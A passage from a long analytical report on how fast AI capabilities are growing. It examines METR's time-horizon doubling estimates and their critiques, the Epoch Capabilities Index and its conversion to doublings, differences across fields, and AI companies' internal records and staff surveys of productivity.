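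METR's November update is the first real test of that forecast. With the 2026 models included, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and no plateau. This counts against the two-part curve, although METR had changed its tasks and only five months had passed since the predicted turn. The curve may already have been too low before then. Starting from Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours for February 2026, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. However, the bottom of METR's interval for that model was five hours, so this result alone could not show that the curve was too low.

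Ge and colleagues described their curve as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Results published since then fit the original, more tentative version better than that title. But Ge and colleagues are still right that if progress comes from a series of separate breakthroughs, anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that more of them will arrive on time.

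### Constant, accelerating or levelling off

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) compares four curves for how AI ability changes with release date. Its statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together from the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four curves fit the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts soon diverge.

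| Path of ability over time | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Shrinks | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Shrinks | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Lengthens until growth stops | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages, with 95% intervals roughly one to four years wide. The dates seem to be based on a month of about 720 clock hours, not the 167 working hours METR uses, which would explain why they are later than other forecasts from the same data. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could fully automate coding.

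Moss's straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (about 131 days), with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. He thinks the interval is too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact. He also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate at every length. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects those tasks, and Moss withdrew his description of METR's method. He did not think the dispute over the level of the horizons affected their growth rate.

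A high R-squared does not show which of these shapes is right. R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, and it was 0.98 for METR's exponential in the original study. The horizons in that study grew more than a thousandfold, so any curve that rises steadily through them will account for most of the variation.

A straight-line fit can have an R-squared of 0.98 even when the growth rate has risen, as a made-up example shows. Suppose someone measures the horizon once a year for seven years, starting at year zero, with no error. The horizon doubles every 215 days for the first five years and every 122 days for the last two. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those eight measurements has an R-squared of 0.98, but its slope gives a doubling time of 183 days, 50% longer than the true doubling time at the end.

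The real data contain fairly good evidence of a change like this. When Moss added METR's older models, he found a visible kink that a single smooth trend did not fit well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, also reports a break, in April 2024. It is therefore unlikely that the rate has been fixed since 2019. It is much harder to tell whether the faster rate has itself stayed constant.

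A test for a break in the trend has to allow for its date being unknown, because picking 2024 after looking at the chart makes the break seem more certain than it is. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge experiments, did this with a Chow scan. It tried every model's release date that left at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after it, and kept the date that most improved on a single line. It repeated the search on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, so the interval on the later doubling time also reflects uncertainty about the date. It found a clear break in December 2025, although in a measure other than the time horizon. METR's 89-day figure has no such interval, and Time Horizon 1.1 has only 11 frontier models to search through.

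The data are even less informative about how far any acceleration will go. The doubling time can shrink without the horizon ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the two cases mathematically and shows that, outside the simplest models, returns observed over a finite period are not enough to determine whether a process will explode. Moss ran into this problem when he fitted a curve that does become infinite, because the data barely moved the estimated date from his starting assumption.

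Forecasts that depend on the shape of the growth curve therefore depend mostly on the forecaster's assumptions. Kwa cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter sets how much easier each successive doubling becomes. Depending on its value, the model forecasts a fully automated coder as early as 2028 or as late as 2050. The choice of curve matters less in the short run. Moss's constant and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart. A joint project can nearly ignore the difference if it expects to deliver in two years, but not if its programme runs for ten.

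### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their simpler model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

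where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the AI model's ability and β sets how steeply success falls with difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method treats f as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend but never go down, and used the same spline for every AI model.

Their fuller model gives each task its own hidden difficulty, based on how long the task takes humans and which family of tasks it belongs to. It also accounts for the fact that an AI model's repeated runs on the same task tend to have similar results. In 83% of cases, an AI model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If the runs were independent, that would happen only about 60% of the time.

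To compare the statistical models, the statisticians repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the missing results. On all 12 measures used to score the predictions, both new models beat a version of METR's curve with one common slope, which Barry had found to predict better than METR's standard version. For most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new models comes from the pooled results.

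The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For AI models, a 30-minute task is only a little harder than a three-minute one, but a five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, although task length increases tenfold in both cases. The refit therefore has the largest effect on models whose horizons fall in the flat stretch. It substantially changes the horizons of six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, that had METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same.

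Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend, and they didn't use release dates in fitting their statistical models. They also plotted each AI model's ability α on a rescaled axis and found that it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's simple curve may in effect be measuring general ability across the whole task suite and expressing it in minutes. The chart holds up well as a record of software ability, but it is a less reliable guide to the actual length of task that a mid-range model could handle.

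This affects the choice of window. Of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, about three lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, a flat stretch where doubling the task length adds little difficulty. The shorter window from Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 60 minutes and avoids this stretch, but it is far noisier. There may also be flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. The horizon would jump in a flat stretch without much gain in ability, and would appear to stall in a steep one.

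Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa had expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and he still doesn't know why it failed.

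### Witkin's critique and the replies

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful and well measured. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* disputes both assumptions. Witkin points out that METR's tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, seldom limit resources and never involve working with other agents. On the messier half of the tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and he thinks METR should have made that its main result. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on both halves, which is a fair reply about how fast models improve but not about how capable they are. Kwa also concedes that developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade, so such tests tend to overstate performance on real work.

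Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, and he estimates that nearly two thirds of those in METR's original suite carried some risk of contamination. Barry's comparison is the best available check. When he used only private tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the general trend. They can't be ruled out for every model, because Opus 4.6 was an exception.

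Witkin's strongest objections concern the people who set the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original HCAST and RE-Bench data contain only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so someone who took longer earned more, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead has little to do with difficulty and could partly explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

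METR did not comment to Transformer, which published the essay, but Kwa's January note covers some of the same ground. He agrees that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers. However, other choices made the recorded times shorter. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the times, and using the ordinary average would raise them by about 25%. These effects only partly offset the much larger gap between METR's contractors and the maintainers who knew the code.

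Defenders of the chart usually argue that inflated task times shift every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the inflation is probably uneven. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but might do a ten-hour task in two hours. Correcting for this would shorten the long tasks most and so lengthen the doubling time.

How much this matters depends on the period measured. If METR has overstated Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two but has the earlier models right, the doubling time rises from 187 days to 202 when measured from GPT-2, which was released in 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, and from 113 days to 193 when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa argues that the long-run slope is fairly safe from such errors because task lengths span a factor of 10,000. He credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR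 may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 because it has timed people on few of its longest tasks.

Witkin is also right that METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler included these errors in a reanalysis and found little effect on the doubling time, but could not test the case Witkin describes, in which the error grows with task length.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most that year. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer that trained on them could have raised its score, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter agreed that single measurements were noisy and easy to game, but said that the six-year trend and similar trends in other data sets were much harder to dispute.

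Witkin goes further than any of these critics. When a reader of Transformer objected that the chart must contain some information, he replied that it should not change anyone's mind at all, except to accept that AI is getting better at software engineering. That is too strong for the long-run trend, which spans more than 13 doublings and would hold even if the human times contained large errors. It is closer to the truth for the hundred-day figure, which is based on a few recent models and on long tasks, most of which METR has not timed.

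## Benchmark indices and other test suites

Other test suites can show whether AI progress also sped up on problems that METR did not choose. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, and shows a fairly clear speed-up in 2024. However, the ECI measures progress in points, and converting those points into a doubling time still requires METR's data.

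### How the index works

A single benchmark is informative for only a short time. Early models score close to zero on it, and within one to three years the best models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. Epoch AI addresses this by combining easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks in the scale at 41.

The statistical model behind the scale comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

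score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Ge and colleagues used, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 145 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 155 should score 88%. The first two five-point gains in capability each add 23 percentage points to the score, but the third adds only 15. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores would climb from near zero to near 100% over a smaller range of capability, so the benchmark would stop distinguishing between the best models sooner.

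Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a program starts with every AI model and every benchmark at the same level, then adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Benchmarks can be compared because some AI models have scores on several of them. In an example from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on a set of contest mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Many pairs of results like this show how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. Epoch can then compare a model tested on only one of them with a model tested on only the other.

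The original data had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted scores had an average R-squared of 0.81. Some of the errors are systematic, because a single score per model doesn't capture specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

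Scores also move after a model's release, because each new result changes the whole fit. In data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. These shifts are within the scores' uncertainty, but they make small differences between leading models hard to interpret.

### Why points cannot double

Only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D) affects the predicted scores. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would not change them, and neither would stretching the scale if the slopes shrank to match. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

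*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 66% higher. On the ECI, they score about 126 and 150, which is 19% higher. These percentages depend on where zero is set, so they don't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is. A doubling of the score would be just as arbitrary.

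Differences between scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves, because changing the scale's zero and unit doesn't affect which of two gains is larger, or by what factor. Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the absolute slope of the trend as meaningless, but a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. The scores themselves are hard to relate to anything outside the index. The LessWrong post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and its discussion give no human baseline and no score that would count as general intelligence. A benchmark is hard on this scale if AI models do badly on it, even if people find it easy.

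### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch has measured the change of pace in two ways, with different data:

| Method | Period covered | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that meet at a break in April 2024 | December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | March 2023 to June 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

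Epoch AI fitted two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break and keeping the one with the best fit, 8 April 2024. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch reports as a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

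The separate lines use scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. One line covers ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The other covers 13 reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Separate lines can also show a sudden jump. In September 2024 the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other one, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. Two lines that have to meet can't show this jump, so they have to bend before it and then climb more steeply. This may partly explain why Epoch's first method gave an earlier date and a slightly higher rate.

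Reasoning models probably aren't the whole explanation. Among non-reasoning models, the record score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year hides this change. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the first year's progress may not have been as slow as it looks. Still, something seems to have improved before the first reasoning models came out.

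Tests for acceleration can also detect a speed-up that isn't there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its own detection method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress. The method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Epoch's later analyses use better statistics and more data, but a break in the ECI trend alone is moderate evidence of acceleration at best.

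### Turning points into doublings

To get a doubling time from the ECI, one needs to know how many points go with one doubling of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated this by fitting a straight line between a model's capability and the logarithm of its 50% horizon:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles when C rises by 0.19 (the natural logarithm of two divided by 3.69). That is about 4.5 points on the ECI, since the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to 0.84 on the paper's scale. At the paper's rate of progress, 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every 125 days. The main text gives five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives about four, which matches the formula.

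Epoch's FAQ rounds the link to 5 points per doubling of the time horizon and describes it as a rough correspondence at the time of the index's launch, but doesn't specify the success rate. Naam and others apply the same 5 points to the 80% horizon. Progress of 14 to 16 points a year is then 2.8 to 3.2 doublings a year, or one every 130 to 114 days. Epoch's two central estimates, 14 and 15.5 points a year, both lie in this range.

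Five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon is probably too many, judging by newer models. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 28.8 points, while the 50% horizon doubled 7.7 times and the 80% horizon 6.8 times. That is about 3.7 points per doubling of the 50% horizon and 4.2 per doubling of the 80% horizon. The next table shows how much the choice of conversion rate matters.

| ECI points per doubling | 14 points a year | 15 points a year | 16 points a year |
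|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Epoch's rule of thumb) | 130 days | 122 days | 114 days |
| 4.5 (the paper's formula) | 117 days | 110 days | 103 days |
| 4.2 (GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, 80% horizon) | 110 days | 102 days | 96 days |
| 3.75 (GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, 50% horizon) | 98 days | 91 days | 86 days |

This table could support almost any of the doubling times people cite. The lower two rows depend on only two models each, so they are not better estimates than the upper two. But they show that the rule of thumb isn't precise enough to tell whether the doubling time is 90 days or 130 days.

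Individual models can also fall far from the fitted line. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but METR's January table gives them horizons of 214 and 320 minutes. The formula had an R-squared of 0.85 on models held out of the fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise. Using SWE-bench Verified to predict METR's horizons was worse than using no benchmark at all, although both test programming.

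A higher R-squared doesn't necessarily mean a more trustworthy link. The post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, reports an R-squared above 0.99 for the 50% horizon, using scores read off a chart of Anthropic's own version of the index. It predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR's longest task at the time took 30 hours, so METR could not have confirmed the 50% figure. The post pointed this out and proposed the 80% horizon as the fairer test.

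The conversion is also partly circular. Researchers estimated the number of points per doubling from METR's horizons, so the result should be close to METR's doubling time. But the ECI kept rising at about 14 points a year into the summer of 2026, when METR's tasks were running out. That is new information, and it makes a sharp slowdown in the first half of 2026 unlikely, but it can't establish that the horizon was doubling every hundred days.

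### Different rates in different fields

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well they predicted results over the next six months. It then added another result to the data and repeated the test.

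On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several curves with continuous acceleration predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate of growth.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

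That leaves three measures that show an acceleration, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. None of the four measures tests such work directly, so the study can't show whether progress on it sped up at all.

Cybersecurity shows how quickly an estimate for one field can change. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. Over a three-year project, task length would grow about 23-fold at the first rate and about 200-fold at the second. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that the institute's newest results were above both trends. This could mean that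 the doubling time has shortened again, or that a few models made a one-off jump.

METR's own comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), covers a wider range of fields. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about once every 20 months. The individual figures are rough, because METR had to estimate how long many of the tasks take people and used benchmarks designed by others, but rough timings alone can't explain why Tesla's doubling time is so much longer.

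A single rate for AI as a whole is an average over fields, and the available benchmarks determine how much each field counts. In the ECI, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this dependence by calculating separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. The software and mathematics versions keep each benchmark's difficulty from the general fit and re-estimate the models' scores using only the chosen tests.

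The rate that matters to a group of countries depends on what they want a model for. If they are worried about cyberattacks, the 4.7-month estimate is more relevant than the ECI. If they want robots or vehicles, neither the ECI nor METR's software trend is a good guide.

### Is there a true scale of capability?

On the usual charts, the ECI rises linearly while the time horizon rises exponentially. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two charts show much the same progress on different scales. Some critics conclude that general capability has no proper scale. In their view, researchers can rank models but can't say how much better one is than another, or whether improvement has sped up.

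Showing that progress has sped up requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement. Raw test scores don't provide one. On a test that is half school arithmetic and half unsolved research problems, going from zero to 50% would take a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 50% to 51%.

Chess-style ratings have equal intervals in one sense, because a given gap in rating always means the same odds of winning. In chess, winning is nearly the same as being good at the game, but elsewhere the odds of success are a poor measure of ability. A model that answers 90% of the questions on a mathematics test correctly has nine times the odds of success of a model that answers 50% correctly, but it isn't necessarily nine times better at mathematics.

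The ECI's equation has a similar problem. On every benchmark, its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Epoch's FAQ says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the choice of curve, and no experiment has shown it.

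Minutes of human work are not units of ability either. If they were, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (about 720) would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

A more damaging possibility is that the ECI and the time horizon share an error, which would make their agreement about 2024 misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If the newer benchmarks lean that way more than the older ones, the index has gradually shifted towards what reasoning models do best. Those models would then gain more points than they would on an index with a fixed mix of skills.

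METR's suite could produce a similar effect because it combines very short single-step tasks with much longer ones. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the task 36% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it completes the task 67% of the time. A steady improvement in reliability would therefore raise scores much more on long tasks than on single-step ones. Frontier models might have appeared to improve faster simply because they had moved on to the long tasks.

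Some of Epoch's results fit this explanation. If the scale were stretched just above GPT-4's level, progress would seem to accelerate for models of every kind once they passed that level, and progress in non-reasoning models did accelerate at about that point. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark rather than several joined together, shows no acceleration. But both results have other possible explanations. Training methods may have improved in 2024, and WeirdML V2 may have too little early data to show an acceleration or may test skills that developers neglected.

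The best reply to the critics is that agreement between imperfect measures is still somewhat informative, as long as their errors are not all the same. METR's tasks were not part of the ECI at its launch. Mistakes in METR's human times can't affect the ECI, which doesn't use them, and Epoch's choice of benchmarks can't affect METR's horizons. But Epoch put the break in METR's data at October 2024, six months later than the break in the ECI, and found an acceleration of 40%, less than half as large as the ECI's.

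To estimate roughly how much the overlap matters, suppose that each measure has a 38% chance of showing a false acceleration, the average rate in the simulations. If the errors were independent, the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index would all be wrong together only about 5% of the time. If all the errors had the same cause, the chance would still be 38%. The real figure is probably in between, because METR's horizons come from separate data, but the mathematics index shares some benchmarks with the ECI, including FrontierMath, and all three measures test similar skills. A real speed-up in programming and mathematics is therefore still more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

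Some of the comparisons that matter most to latecomers don't need a scale with equal intervals. If a follower reaches today's frontier score in eight months, its lag is eight months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The size of the capability gap does depend on the scale. With a hundred-day doubling time, a lag of 200 days is a fourfold gap in time horizon but about 8 points on the ECI. Governments can therefore measure how long it would take them to catch up to today's frontier with more confidence than they can measure how much worse their models would be.

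## Records of AI work inside the companies

METR and Epoch AI measure AI models on tasks chosen for tests. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released some information about how their models perform in their own researchers' everyday work. These records help show whether the rapid doubling on tests also happens in real work. They also give evidence on whether AI is now helping to build its successors, which could keep shortening the doubling time and soon make any fixed estimate of it out of date.

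### What OpenAI and Google published

In September 2026 OpenAI published a post about how AI was speeding up its research. The post gave the models' success rates on tasks of various lengths, month by month, from January to July. In November OpenAI released a revision with a longer series, more detail and a changed method. Google DeepMind included a very similar chart in its release of Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period.

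The tasks in these charts came from the companies' own work. A METR task has a scoring program and often a timed human attempt, but a request from a colleague has neither, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the result was good enough. The task's length is usually an estimate, since people rarely repeat a finished job by hand just to time it.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared both charts with forecasts based on tests. By his reading, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's own figure is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two companies may be closer than they look.

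Naam then used the ECI scores of the same companies' models, and the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points, to estimate what 80% horizon the models should have on METR's scale. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-task figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its real-task figure. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

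### Why real tasks look so much shorter

Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and specialists who know it are much faster. Naam accepts this but points out that estimates of the difference went up to about tenfold, well short of 33 or 41. In METR's small experiment with its own code, the difference was 5-fold to 18-fold. If OpenAI and Google counted their specialists' time, a correction of that size would shrink the gap considerably:

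| How much faster specialists are | Gap left at OpenAI | Gap left at Google |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| 5 times | 6.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| 10 times | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 18 times | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

Impossible requests can also have a surprisingly large effect, because an 80% success rate leaves room for only one failure in five. Take the model from the earlier example, which has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12. Suppose that a share u of all requests, whatever their length, can't be done by anyone. The model's observed success rate is then (1 − u) × p, where p is its success rate on the requests that are possible. Solving for the two horizons gives:

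| Share of impossible requests | Observed 80% horizon | Observed 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 5.4 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 15% | 2.4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 20% | None | 33 minutes |

If 20% of requests are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks, although its ability hasn't changed. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is meant to remove this effect, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But a small error in the assumed share would change the 16-minute figure a great deal.

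People may also apply a stricter standard than a scoring program does. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. If OpenAI's researchers were that strict, a model that passed automatic tests 90% of the time would satisfy them about 45% of the time. Unlike the difference in timing, this is a real shortfall in what the models can do for their users.

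Naam is therefore right that a nine-hour horizon does not mean a model can be trusted with nine hours of a researcher's work. The factors of 33 and 41 are much less reliable, because they combine differences in whose time is counted and what standards apply with an uncertain conversion from ECI points. Only part of each factor reflects the models' lack of ability.

### Does the gap grow?

A 33-fold gap between the index-based estimate and performance on real work doesn't by itself change the doubling time. The gap equals about five doublings. If the length of tasks models can complete doubled every hundred days both on tests and in real work, models would need about 500 days to do on real work what the estimate implies they can do now. The argument against late starters would still hold, since the same discount would apply to everyone's models.

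Naam's claim about growth counts more heavily against the hundred-day doubling time. He reports that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict if extended. If the horizon had doubled every hundred days, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.3 in those four months.

In the example above, a rise in impossible requests from 10% to 15% would more than cancel a doubling of the 80% horizon, and a change that small is easy to miss in records like these. Naam's correction would have to track the share of impossible requests to within a few percentage points to rule out such a rise.

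The mix of tasks may have changed as well, because people tend to give better models harder work. Suppose that in January a model can complete 80% of routine half-hour jobs and 40% of difficult ones, and researchers send it only the routine ones. By October it can complete 95% of the routine jobs and 65% of the difficult ones, so researchers send it equal numbers of each. Its recorded success rate on half-hour jobs is still 80%, although it has improved on both kinds. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Company records can also overstate progress if researchers learn which jobs a model fails at and stop sending them.

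Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a growth rate. OpenAI's series is more useful because a hundred-day doubling time would mean about 6.5-fold growth from January to October, which would be hard to miss if the mix of tasks stayed the same. If the mix changed, slow growth is moderate evidence that models became useful to researchers more slowly than test scores suggested, and weaker evidence about the models' ability.

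Anthropic, by contrast, has published a result that shows fast progress on work closer to what Naam has in mind. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, that period ends before the months in which Naam found slow growth, and no one outside Anthropic has audited its figures.

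### What Anthropic and its staff report

Companies also publish measures of how much AI contributes to their research. The best known comes from Anthropic, whose engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

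Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that the figure still implies a large productivity gain. In every standard economic model he considered, coding agents more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

The estimated gain in output depends on the assumed quality of the code. In one common economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output grows by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times.

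Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude does has risen even faster. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of the company's research from start to finish, and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. The share can double only about twice more before it reaches 100%.

Staff surveys give the most dramatic numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence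 because people put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain does not translate into an equal gain for the whole company.

Such a number is hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. On a straightforward reading, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee instead did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

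In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain from AI of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR doubts even this figure, with some reason, because the developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

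### METR's investigation at Anthropic

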